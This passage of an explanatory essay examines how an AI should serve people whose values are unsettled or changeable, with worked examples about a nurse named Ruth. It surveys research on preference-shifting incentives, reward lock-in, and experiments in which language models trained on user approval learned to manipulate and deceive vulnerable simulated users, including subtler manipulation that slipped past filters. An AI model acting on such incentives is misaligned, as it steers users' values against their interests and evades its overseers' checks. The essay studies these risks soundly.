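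Simplicity doesn't help in the same way with values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. A program that describes Ruth's real values and biases needs only a short extra instruction to reverse both. If the original program were a million characters long, the reversed one might need a few dozen more, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

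Preferring the shortest account may even favour the wrong answer. A program that describes only what Ruth does needs little extra code to represent her as valuing nothing, or as wanting exactly what she does. A realistic account of her values is longer because it also has to specify her biases and how strong they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

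This last step is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a strange language in which the right answer happens to be the shortest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. The choice between explanations is also less harmless than it was with the angels, because an AI that maximised Ruth's reversed values would lie to her patients whenever it could.

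### What added assumptions can do

People regularly guess one another's values, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. If Ruth puts salt in her coffee and grimaces, her colleagues assume that she mistook it for sugar, without considering that she might have wanted to ruin her coffee.

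If we assume that Ruth usually chooses what she values more when a question is simple and she is well rested, we can rule out the strangest explanations of her choices, such as reversed values. But this assumption doesn't settle harder cases. A commenter on Armstrong's essay imagines an AI that sees someone drink coffee every morning and infers that they would rather not need it. Another AI sees that people who try heroin want more, and infers that not taking it was a mistake. Most of us accept the first inference more readily than the second, but both treat some of a person's actions as errors, and someone has to decide which actions count as errors.

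Looking inside a person might reveal some of what their behaviour doesn't show about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice stays in, and two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could explain why. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

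If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it stays in when it expects to win or to lose. Even then, we would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist would need further assumptions to say which activity represents what.

The theorem limits how we can interpret the table of Ruth's verdicts, but it doesn't stop us from filling it in. An observer who knew what she would do in every situation would know what she would say about artificial wombs after each history, but couldn't tell from this which histories were admissible. If Ruth buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the advertisement may have changed what she wants or led her to act against what she still wants. Both explanations fit the purchase,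 so ruling out manipulation takes a normative assumption too.

The theorem does not refute the discovery reading either, because a person could have a definite value that nobody can infer from their behaviour. One commenter made this point against Steiner and added that we can learn a good deal from evolution about what people probably want. Steiner replied that evolution helps only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and that learning this takes the same kind of interpretation.

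### Evidence that could separate the readings

If the discovery reading is right, people should converge as they learn more. Researchers could run the test suggested for the meat lessons, giving two groups the same arguments in different orders, and then let the groups discuss them with each other for several months. If there was an answer to find, the groups should reach similar views, and people who changed their minds should be able to identify what they had missed. If both groups know the same facts and still disagree on average, that counts against a hidden answer they all share. It isn't decisive, because a defender of the discovery reading can always say the groups needed longer, so for the test to be fair, the defender should say in advance how much reflection would be enough.

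To test the modelling reading, researchers could fit several models to the same person's answers. One might treat hasty answers as mistakes, another discount answers given under social pressure, and a third take every answer at face value. If all three attribute the same verdict to Ruth, the choice of model doesn't affect that verdict. If they disagree, researchers could explain the models to her and ask which one describes her best. If she steadily preferred one, they would have less reason to think the others describe her. If her preference also changed with the order of the explanations, they would have little reason to suppose that she has a hidden answer.

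The commitment reading predicts that deciding itself makes a difference. Suppose volunteers find it hard to choose between two charities, even when either one is slightly improved. Half choose a charity and commit to it, and the rest get one at random. After both groups have worked for the same number of months, researchers slightly improve the charity each person didn't join. If the people who committed are more likely to stay, familiarity with the work can't be the whole explanation.

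They might still be staying only to be consistent, as people do with other choices. Researchers could ask them whether they regard their commitment as a good reason to stay, or would be glad to be talked out of it. But even a clear answer would show only that people treat commitments as reasons. No experiment can establish Chang's claim that commitments actually create reasons.

Different readings may be right about different verdicts. A diner who tries escamoles may well learn something that was already true of their own tastes. Many Americans who answered the reporter survey in 1948 may have had no single view without a decision about which of their answers to count. A nurse who has worked in both a hospice and a ward for premature babies and still can't rank them may have nothing left to find out before she chooses.

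## See how an AI can go wrong when values are unsettled

Suppose Ruth still can't rank the hospice and the ward for premature babies, and she has an AI assistant meant to help her get what she values. The articles it finds, the visits it arranges and the answers it gives her can all affect which job she comes to prefer. If its developers then score it on how happy she is with her job, they are scoring it against a preference it helped to create.

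Armstrong describes the resulting dilemma in the "Contingent means manipulable" section of *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. If Ruth's later values depend on what happens to her, a capable agent can steer them by influencing those events. But if no event is allowed to settle her values, the agent has no target wherever they are unsettled.

The agent doesn't need to mean any harm. Suppose the ward has a vacancy now and the hospice has none for a year. Ruth is then much easier to satisfy if she comes to love working with babies than if she comes to long for the hospice, so an agent that gets credit only for satisfying her has a reason to book the visit to the ward first. Similarly, an AI choosing for the child who will take either parent's career advice could ask the parent who would name the easier career to arrange.

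Even if the agent were forbidden to influence Ruth at all, somebody would still have to decide what it should do where her values are unsettled. Armstrong argues that any rule for filling such gaps is itself a value judgement. He asks, for example, whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. He answers, "do you want it to?", and adds that people will probably decide this while sober.

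A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests that the world should always move towards the values of the people alive at the time. This seems fair only if no agent can choose what those people will value.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives every step a number and never changes. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

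In their version, the agent's actions can also change the person's cognitive state, written θ. If the world is in state *s* and the agent takes action *a*, then

*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

is the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so two versions of the same person can give the same step different numbers. The designer has to decide whose numbers the agent should add up.

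Suppose a user enjoys reading novels and rates each day of it at 5. On day one, the AI can turn the user into someone who enjoys scrolling through a feed and, from day two, rates each day of it at 9. The change carries a penalty of 3. The user's original self would rate a day of the feed at 1.

| | Day 1 | Days 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 25 |
| Change, with each day's self judging its own day | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 38 |
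| Change, with the original self judging every day | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 6 |

If each day's self judges its own day, the AI should make the change, because the change totals 38 and leaving the user alone totals 25. If the original self judges all five days, the AI should leave the user alone, because the change then totals only 6 against the same 25.

Under the rule that favours the change, a larger initial loss only increases the number of days before the change comes out ahead. Over *H* days, the change yields 2 + 9(*H* − 1) points and novels yield 5*H*, so the change is ahead after two days (11 against 10). If it took 300 points off the first day's total instead of 3, it would be ahead after 77 days. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for the simple case where the person can change once and never change back. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if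 the average rating afterwards would be higher than any the AI could achieve without it.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the change is bad. Suppose the AI spends a tedious hour on day one explaining chamber music, and the user loves string quartets from then on. The ratings could be the same as in the table, but many people would call this an education. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing the story in one of their examples can make the same influence seem desirable.

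### Eight ways to add up the ratings

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have when the user may change. To apply them all to the novel reader, suppose that after changing, the user would rate a day of novels at 2, and that without the AI, the user would have kept reading novels.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's self rates that moment | Makes the change (38 against 25) |
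| Final reward | The last self rates everything | Makes the change (35 against 25) |
| Initial reward | The first self rates everything | Leaves the user alone (25 against 6) |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | Leaves the user alone (25 against 6) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment's self, but the AI may not alter how the person would have developed | Leaves the user alone (the change is forbidden) |
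| Myopic reward | The present self, with the AI planning one step ahead | Leaves the user alone (5 against 2) |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider correct | Depends on which self they choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Leaves the user alone (the original self would lose 19) |

Most of these objectives protect the novel reader, but each has trouble with some other case.

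Real-time and final reward create the clearest incentives for an AI to change people. In one of the paper's examples, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 now, but at 100 once he believed them. Real-time reward favours converting him if the AI plans at least three steps ahead. Final reward favours it even over a single step, because only Bob's rating after he converts counts. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

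An AI that counts only the initial self's ratings can still have a reason to influence people. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns what he likes. The best policy by those ratings is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, to draw him back in against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not help, because if the AI has kept him believing in conspiracy theories, he will probably ask for more of them.

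Initial reward can also lead an AI to change someone for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. An AI serving that ambition would push him into poetry. He would then hate it, but the AI would keep encouraging him because the unhappy poet's ratings don't count. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, because without the AI Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so all the selves whose ratings count want him to be a poet.

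A myopic AI, which plans only one step ahead, has no reason to change someone for later gain, but it can still do harm. If clickbait gets a better rating today but leaves the user disillusioned next week, the AI will choose clickbait. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this.

Privileged reward includes proposals to follow a person's extrapolated volition. This approach works if the designers know which self to trust. But if Ruth's equally reasonable ideal selves disagree about artificial wombs, designers who choose one of them settle the question for her.

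The two remaining objectives can make an AI too passive. Constrained real-time reward would prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job, since both are supposed to change how people develop. It also requires the designer to know how someone would have developed without the AI, which is hard to work out for a person who has consulted one every day for ten years.

ParetoUD allows the AI to influence a person if no possible self would be worse off than if the AI had done nothing. A commenter on Armstrong's essay recalls a legend about a similar rule: the ancient Sumerians carried out a major decision only if they agreed to it both drunk and sober. If the AI could find novels that both the original and the changed user would rate a point higher, ParetoUD would favour recommending them. But Bob's two selves want opposite things, so under ParetoUD the AI should do nothing for him.

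Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, which makes the test almost trivial. That is slightly unfair, because inaction fails ParetoUD whenever some other policy is better for one self and no worse for the rest. But an assistant would rarely find such a policy on the questions that matter most to Ruth, because the Ruth who joined the parish and the Ruth who spent her evenings arguing about women's work would veto many of each other's choices.

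Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single definition of the best behaviour for an AI when people's preferences can change. Their tiny examples show that each of the eight objectives can fail, but not how often, and a ninth might do better. The problems remained even when the AI had full knowledge of every self and of how its actions would change the person, so learning more about Ruth would not be enough to solve them. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone who is changing.

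### Testing the incentive

As its creators acknowledge, the 2024 model can't directly represent a preference about how one's preferences change, such as Ruth's resentment at a chatbot that led her to a view without her knowledge. Kanwal and Tran extend the model by limiting how far a system may change someone. They also separate beliefs from preferences, so the model can distinguish telling Ruth a fact from changing what she cares about. One of their limits requires that the person, once changed, would endorse the whole course of events. On its own, this limit would allow the novel reader's conversion, because the changed user is happy with it, so preventing such a conversion depends on the other limits. Their paper sketches the approach, which they have not tried on real users.

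Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' approval would produce manipulation. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users it had talked to. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers assumed that users who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and talk users into it, much as the AI in the five-day example turns the novel reader into someone who rates their days more highly.

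In another setting, users asked for something like therapy. Even when only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. When the researchers used other language models to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

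Williams and colleagues wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, and they admit that the smoking set-up is unrealistic. So the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn in training to act on an incentive to influence people, but it is little evidence of how many real people would change.

### Lock-in across a whole population

An AI that learns from its users and then advises them could lock in the views of a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models an AI and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI combines everyone's opinions and reports the result. Each user treats this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, which they therefore count twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and reports it back to everyone.

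Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each user's opinion and λ₂ how much weight each user gives the AI's. With *n* users, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

*n* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. An open value has no correct answer for the group to miss, but the same loop could still make people agree confidently on something they would otherwise have disagreed about.

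Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, held through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, the decline on their main measure was not quite statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. The study also measured only what people wrote about, and people can write about fewer moral subjects without changing their values.

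### What people ask assistants to judge

The most direct field evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read and rate the conversations. One rating measured how far users handed their moral judgements over to the AI. "Tell me if I'm a good person" is an example of the moderate level, and "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of the severe level. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

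Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. The researchers also rated whether conversations could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over personal decisions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three measures, compared with under 1% of those on software.

In the moral cases, users mostly asked about someone they knew, or whether they had behaved badly themselves. Claude often gave a firm verdict, such as calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", without helping users work out what they thought was acceptable. Almost all of these users had asked for a verdict, and few disputed the one they got.

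Conversations like these could easily shape people's values, but the study doesn't show how often they did. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who had made a value judgement that wasn't their own, and found none in the 1.5 million conversations. They warn that their method could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation. A search for regret would also miss the people who were influenced most successfully, because they are content with their new judgement.

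Sharma and colleagues also assume that people already have values that an AI can distort. That is reasonable when someone knows what they expect of a partner. But if a woman has never decided how much independence she would give up for a relationship, Claude's judgment of her boyfriend may help settle the question without replacing an earlier answer.

In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those classified as moderate or severe for moral judgements got a thumbs-up more often than average. The few in which users seemed to regret a value judgement they had made got a thumbs-up much less often. So users' immediate ratings are a poor way to detect these problems. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether this was due to changes in Claude, its users or the kinds of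 conversation people rate.

Random assignment gives better evidence of cause, but the main field experiment that used it measured views on a policy. In that experiment, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to argue about basic income. It seldom had an opportunity to do so, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site partway through to create more.

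Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues had paid people to discuss social media with a version of the chatbot that was either favourable to it or balanced. The favourable version improved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot that judges people's relationships doesn't need to steer the conversation to that subject, because its users bring it up themselves. Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues found effects on moral verdicts two weeks after a conversation, so some of these users' verdicts have probably changed too, though nobody has measured how many.

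### Teachers and friends do it too

Teachers, friends and parents change what people value, and few of us would want to have grown up without them. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. They consider influence on people's preferences natural and unavoidable. Why should that influence be worse when it comes from an AI?

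If people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot like Claude, the rates that Sharma and colleagues found would mean at least 10,000 severe cases a day of people handing over their moral judgement to it. Friends and teachers surely give far more moral advice than that, but they disagree with one another, so their biases partly cancel out across a population. A single model that is slightly too quick to tell people to leave their partners can push millions of people in the same direction.

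An assistant's incentives also differ from a friend's, though less clearly. Friends like to be liked and often flatter, but an assistant may be retrained on the approval of millions of strangers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards whatever suits its owner and then appears to be serving those wishes. Advertisers have always wanted to do this, but they had to appeal to many people at once, while an assistant can tailor its case to one person. The warning is about what could happen, and the evidence on present training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of human preferences of the kind developers use to train assistants. They used prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over people's judgement, and found that choosing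 the answers this model scored highest did not make such behaviour much more or less common.

An AI's influence may also be harder to notice than a person's. If Ruth's friend belongs to the parish, Ruth knows it and can allow for it when they talk about artificial wombs. She can't see the instructions a company has given her assistant. Comparing its answers with those her coworkers get might not help, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with almost everyone except the people it could exploit. But people often miss human influence too. Sharma and colleagues mention people who lose themselves in a relationship for decades without realising it.

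These differences are matters of degree, and they don't make influence illegitimate merely because it comes from an AI. Sharma and colleagues compare assistants to doctors, who control their patients' treatment and much of what patients know about it. People accept this because doctors train in medical ethics and have a duty to respect their patients' choices. If Ruth's assistant gives her accurate facts and good arguments on both sides, and has no hidden aim, their conversation seems as acceptable as a talk with a well-read colleague. If the assistant refused to discuss artificial wombs, she would still be influenced, but more by whatever else happened to her, such as her father's illness or a friendly parish.

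## Choose how an AI should act where values are unsettled

Since Ruth's assistant can't avoid influencing her, its developers have to decide how it should act on matters she hasn't settled. Alignment researchers disagree about how hard this is. Some think an AI powerful enough to shape the future will inevitably settle people's open values, so somebody has to work out how it should settle them. Others think it's ordinary for people to have open values, and that good secretaries and friends cope with this every day.

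### Must an AI settle what people have not?

Stuart Armstrong argues that developers can't make an AI safe first and give it human values later, because which effects count as "large" or "dangerous" depends on what people care about. Developers might ask an AI to make an exact copy of a strawberry and require only that it have no large or dangerous effects on the rest of the world. Its work might slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing everybody would move far less mass, but nobody would want the AI to do that to keep the planets on course. Even a cautious AI therefore has to weigh its effects against one another, and in unfamiliar situations this means extending people's values to questions they have never considered.

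In Armstrong's hardest case, an AI's actions will determine which of two new AI designs people use, and either design would take the world into unknown territory. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks the AI should act as a well-motivated personal assistant would, by telling people about both possibilities, giving them true and useful information about the consequences, and letting them choose. If it can foresee that their answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask them how they would like to be asked. If that doesn't help, it can choose at random or take an average. Shah expects that an AI will seldom go badly wrong just because it knows too little about people's values, since most gaps in its knowledge won't come up, won't matter much, or will be easy to fill by asking.

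This is convincing for a choice like Ruth's. Her assistant doesn't need a theory of what she ultimately values to arrange visits to a hospice and a ward, and it shouldn't treat her openness as a fault to repair. At fifty-four she may rightly care about things she dismisses at forty-four, and later generations may rightly care about things we don't, so an AI that settled every question now would overrule both her older self and those generations.

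But Shah's fallbacks involve value choices too. Choosing at random treats the options as equally acceptable, and averaging them requires a common scale. Asking people works only if they can think about the answer without anyone steering them.

Wei Dai argues that people need protection while they are still working out what they value. Even an AI trying to help could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could invent pleasures they found irresistible, or answer a request for moral arguments with ones that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

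A friend might send Ruth a philosophical argument that another AI may have designed to persuade her. Shah suggests that her AI assistant could warn her that the argument is one-sided, or that a different argument would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read it. Dai replies that bad counterarguments persuade people too, so Ruth can't rely on the ones her assistant finds. Cautious people might stop discussing philosophy with anyone, and incautious people might end up with views somebody else chose for them.

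Shah thinks the disagreement is mostly about probabilities. He guessed that an AI that isn't trying to do what people want is about 100 times as likely as persuasion by AI to cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He called his numbers "very fake". Dai's figure was between one and five times. If the risk from an AI that isn't trying to do what people want is 10%, the risk from persuasion is 0.1% on Shah's figure and between 2% and 10% on Dai's.

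Nobody has the data to settle this. But AI can already out-argue elite debaters in text, so Dai's concern about persuasion doesn't depend on distant technology. An AI needs to know which ways of reaching a conclusion about artificial wombs would leave the decision with Ruth, though it may not need to know what she will conclude.

### Follow her instructions

The simplest rule is for the assistant to do what Ruth tells it today. A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, an online discussion of the rules Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, attributes this approach to OpenAI and reports that many acquaintances prefer it. They worry that a model with long-term goals might decide it had to escape human control for the greater good. A model that only carries out the day's instructions would have less reason to escape.

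People usually don't act on a guess about what a friend would want unless the friend would readily agree with it. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful person should follow this rule, because people are bad at making such guesses and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument for the guess and still disagrees, the helper shouldn't act on it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the same rule is enough for a very powerful AI. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why a wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred tells it to stop talking back. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between having given him the genie and having shot him.

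Following Ruth's instructions is less dangerous, but they aren't enough to guide the assistant where her values are unsettled. If she asks for help choosing a job, she hasn't said which workplace to visit first, and the order may affect what she comes to want. After a year of conversations, her instructions may also partly reflect what the assistant has told her. And if she asks it in March to stop her from taking the ward job, then tells it in June to apply, an assistant that simply obeys her would follow the June request only because it came later.

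### Act only on what she would always want

The assistant could instead act only on the stable core of Ruth's values, so that she could not later object to what it did, however she changes. This works well as a set of prohibitions. For example, the assistant can refuse to help anyone torment an animal without predicting how Ruth will change over the next ten years.

It is a poor guide to what the assistant should do because, like Carroll and colleagues' rule that no possible self may lose out, it would usually lead the assistant to do nothing. Doing nothing has consequences too. If applications for the ward close on Friday and the assistant doesn't mention them, it has helped send her to the hospice.

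A more powerful AI would have even fewer neutral options. People can't foresee most of the effects their actions have on the weather, so they leave them to chance. One reader of Armstrong's argument imagines an AI that could knock an apple off a table by running a fan for a few minutes, but foresees that this would also steer a hurricane. Once it knew that, the AI would be choosing the hurricane's path whether or not it turned on the fan.

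Steven Byrnes suggests a looser version of the rule. An AI could watch many videos, learn which actions people generally regard as uncontroversial, and take only those. It could still make tea, but faced with a runaway trolley, it would report that neither choice was clearly acceptable, do nothing, and leave the decision to its supervisor. This seems sensible for a household robot. It is less useful for questions about artificial wombs, since people haven't lived with them long enough to agree on what is normal.

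### Keep her options open

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want after improvement, but should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" The AI would need much more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to steer it away from one. An extrapolation's positive instructions should lose weight as it moves further from people's present wishes and becomes less predictable, while its warnings should lose weight more slowly.

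Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

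Ruth's choice of job shows why keeping options open can be better than guessing. Let plan P be a permanent post on the ward, and plan Q a permanent post at the hospice. She could also wait, taking temporary shifts at both for a year. Suppose there are two people she might become. One would value P at 10 and Q at 0, the other would value P at 0 and Q at 10, and both would value waiting at 8. If *p* is the chance that she becomes the one who prefers P, the expected values are

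P: 10*p*

Q: 10(1 − *p*)

waiting: 8.

| Chance that she comes to prefer P | P | Q | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 8 | Wait |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | 8 | Wait |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 8 | P or wait |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8 | P |

Waiting is best unless one of the two selves is more than 80% likely, so the assistant can give good advice with only a rough forecast of what Ruth will come to value. This depends on her losing little by waiting. If both selves valued the year of temporary shifts at only 4, she should take a permanent post now, even if the two selves were equally likely.

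So far, the assistant has only predicted *p*. Suppose it can also change *p*. Ruth starts at 50%, so waiting is worth 8. If the assistant tells her only the most moving stories from the ward and raises the chance to 95%, P is worth 9.5. The same rule that had the assistant wait while she was undecided now gives it a reason to make up her mind for her, because doing so gains 1.5 points.

A small push wouldn't make P better than waiting, because raising the chance from 50% to 75% makes P worth only 7.5. This suggests limiting how much influence the assistant may have, and Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. But a limit of 25 percentage points would protect Ruth only if she started near the middle. If she started at 70%, the assistant could still move her to 95%.

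Another solution is to score each plan by the chance that Ruth would have come to prefer it without the assistant's influence. P would then be worth 5 however many stories the assistant told, so the assistant would gain nothing by telling them. But someone would have to estimate how Ruth would have developed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues found the same difficulty with rules of this kind.

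It can also be hard to tell which choice keeps options open. Dai points out that whether an effect is reversible depends on what one cares about. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might want all available money spent on preventing humanity from settling space, and regard money spent on anything else as an irreversible loss. Similarly, a year of temporary shifts seems harmless if Ruth is choosing between two jobs, but it may be the most harmful option if she might come to want a child of her own, since she is already forty-four. Keeping options open works best when we have a short list of things the person might come to care about.

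### Construct an answer from smaller preferences

Armstrong thinks that human values will soon become fixed anyway, and that it would be better to construct a stable set deliberately than to let them drift until they stop. In 2019 he published a plan for combining a person's preferences at a particular time into a single utility function, which he acknowledges would be constructed rather than discovered.

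The plan starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes mentally between situations that differ in one respect. Wishing to be rich instead of poor is one example. Armstrong looks for these preferences in people's thoughts because he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't reveal what people value. He acknowledges that counting these thoughts as the person's preferences is a normative assumption.

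Most people have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI would have to work out how they would answer hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants the questions to be short, because a long series of them could create the preferences it was meant to reveal. The AI would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, and add them up, weighted by strength. It would usually give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, which people understand poorly. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others.

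Suppose Ruth wants to work with babies, with a weight of 3, and to have a short commute, with a weight of 2. Both wishes favour the ward. She also wants to be with people at the end of their lives, with a weight of 4, which favours the hospice. The ward scores higher, by 5 to 4. But Ruth would also like to care less about convenience, and this reduces the weight of the commute to 0.5, so the hospice now scores higher, by 4 to 3.5.

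A complete function would give the AI an answer to every question, including those on which Ruth has no view. Armstrong also expects even a poor approximation of this function to prevent most disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all contact between people because other people sometimes cause pain. An AI clever enough to carry out this plan would also know that most people would hate total loneliness. Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI.

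He also hopes that the details of the method won't matter much, because every reasonable version would avoid disaster. That may be true, but the details matter for Ruth's job. If her wish to care less about convenience had lowered the commute's weight only to 1.5, the ward would have scored higher, 4.5 to 4. The weights might also depend on which questions the AI considered first.

Dai doubts that existing methods could extend some preferences. Many people value the existence of happy minds, but to apply this preference to every possible world, an AI would need to know which physical systems have minds. That is a hard philosophical problem, and finding patterns in people's answers may not solve it.

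Armstrong himself lists several unsolved problems. A utility function built from a bigot's preferences would be bigoted. A function fixed today may leave little room for moral growth, which many people consider part of who they are. People also tend to disagree when an AI tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in constructing the function, and adds that the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting the function if it seemed safe enough. Such manipulation would bring back the influence that his short questions were meant to prevent.

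Kaj Sotala objects that people's conscious preferences come from a deeper learning process, which seeks rewards they may know nothing about. On this view, the opinions about reporters that Americans gave in the 1948 survey were strategies for getting something else. Changing the order of the questions brought different information to mind but didn't change their values.

In Sotala's example, someone who feels unsafe has come to associate cheesecake with safety, so they consciously want as much of it as possible. An AI that takes this preference at face value fills the world with cheesecake, but the person feels no safer.

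Armstrong's method discounts preferences that rest on false beliefs, so it could handle this case if the AI discovered what the person expected cheesecake to do for them. But the expectation is unconscious, so short questions might not reveal it. Serving the deeper process directly might not help either. Sotala suspects that this process is even less defined than people's conscious values, since it may have no concept of survival, let alone of a good life. Byrnes replies that people can simply side with their conscious selves, but either way somebody has to choose which level the AI serves.

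### Protect the way her values change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the idea that an assistant should serve a fixed set of preferences. If Ruth changes her mind because she learned a fact, the assistant can follow her better-informed view. But people's values can also drift, or change when they deliberately take up a new way of life. The new values may be no better informed than the old, so information alone gives the assistant no reason to favour either.

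*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead that developers train assistants to meet a shared standard of what a good assistant does. The assistant would accept that some options may be impossible to rank, and would help Ruth make an informed choice without pretending to know which job was better. It would let her values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting her. It would also refuse to harm other people for her. Developers already train models on human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so they could use similar methods to teach this standard.

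Dai once suggested a similar two-stage approach. An AI would first learn how a person wanted to live while they worked out their values, perhaps somewhere safe, with people to talk to and nobody pressing them. It would then learn their values only from lives lived that way. Shah noted that this assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go. They may ask for freedom from manipulation when they would be better off hearing the AI's arguments. Dai agreed, and said he wanted that freedom only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him safely.

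Kanwal and Tran try to express such protections mathematically. Their model has five limits, which would apply to Ruth's assistant roughly as follows:

| Limit | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The assistant doesn't set her wants, goals and commitments against one another, for example by urging her to work overtime to support a family she then never sees. |
| Reflective endorsement | When Ruth looks back at the end of the period, she doesn't seriously regret how things went. |
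| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. |
| Epistemic integrity | The assistant doesn't add to the factual errors that affect what she wants. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it preserves her ability to shape her future, including her ability to think again. |

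Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure most of these things and how strict each limit should be. The baseline is especially difficult. For a careers adviser it might be very little intervention, but for a tutor it might be what a good human teacher would do. If Ruth were addicted to gambling, using how she would have developed if left alone as the baseline would protect the addiction. Kanwal and Tran accept that somebody still has to judge which changes are improvements.

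Armstrong's point that every solution involves a value choice therefore applies here too, but the choice is now about which ways of forming a view are acceptable for Ruth, which people may agree on more easily. Her friends in the parish and her friends who argue about women's work would give her opposite advice on artificial wombs, but both groups would probably agree that nobody should settle the question by lying to her.

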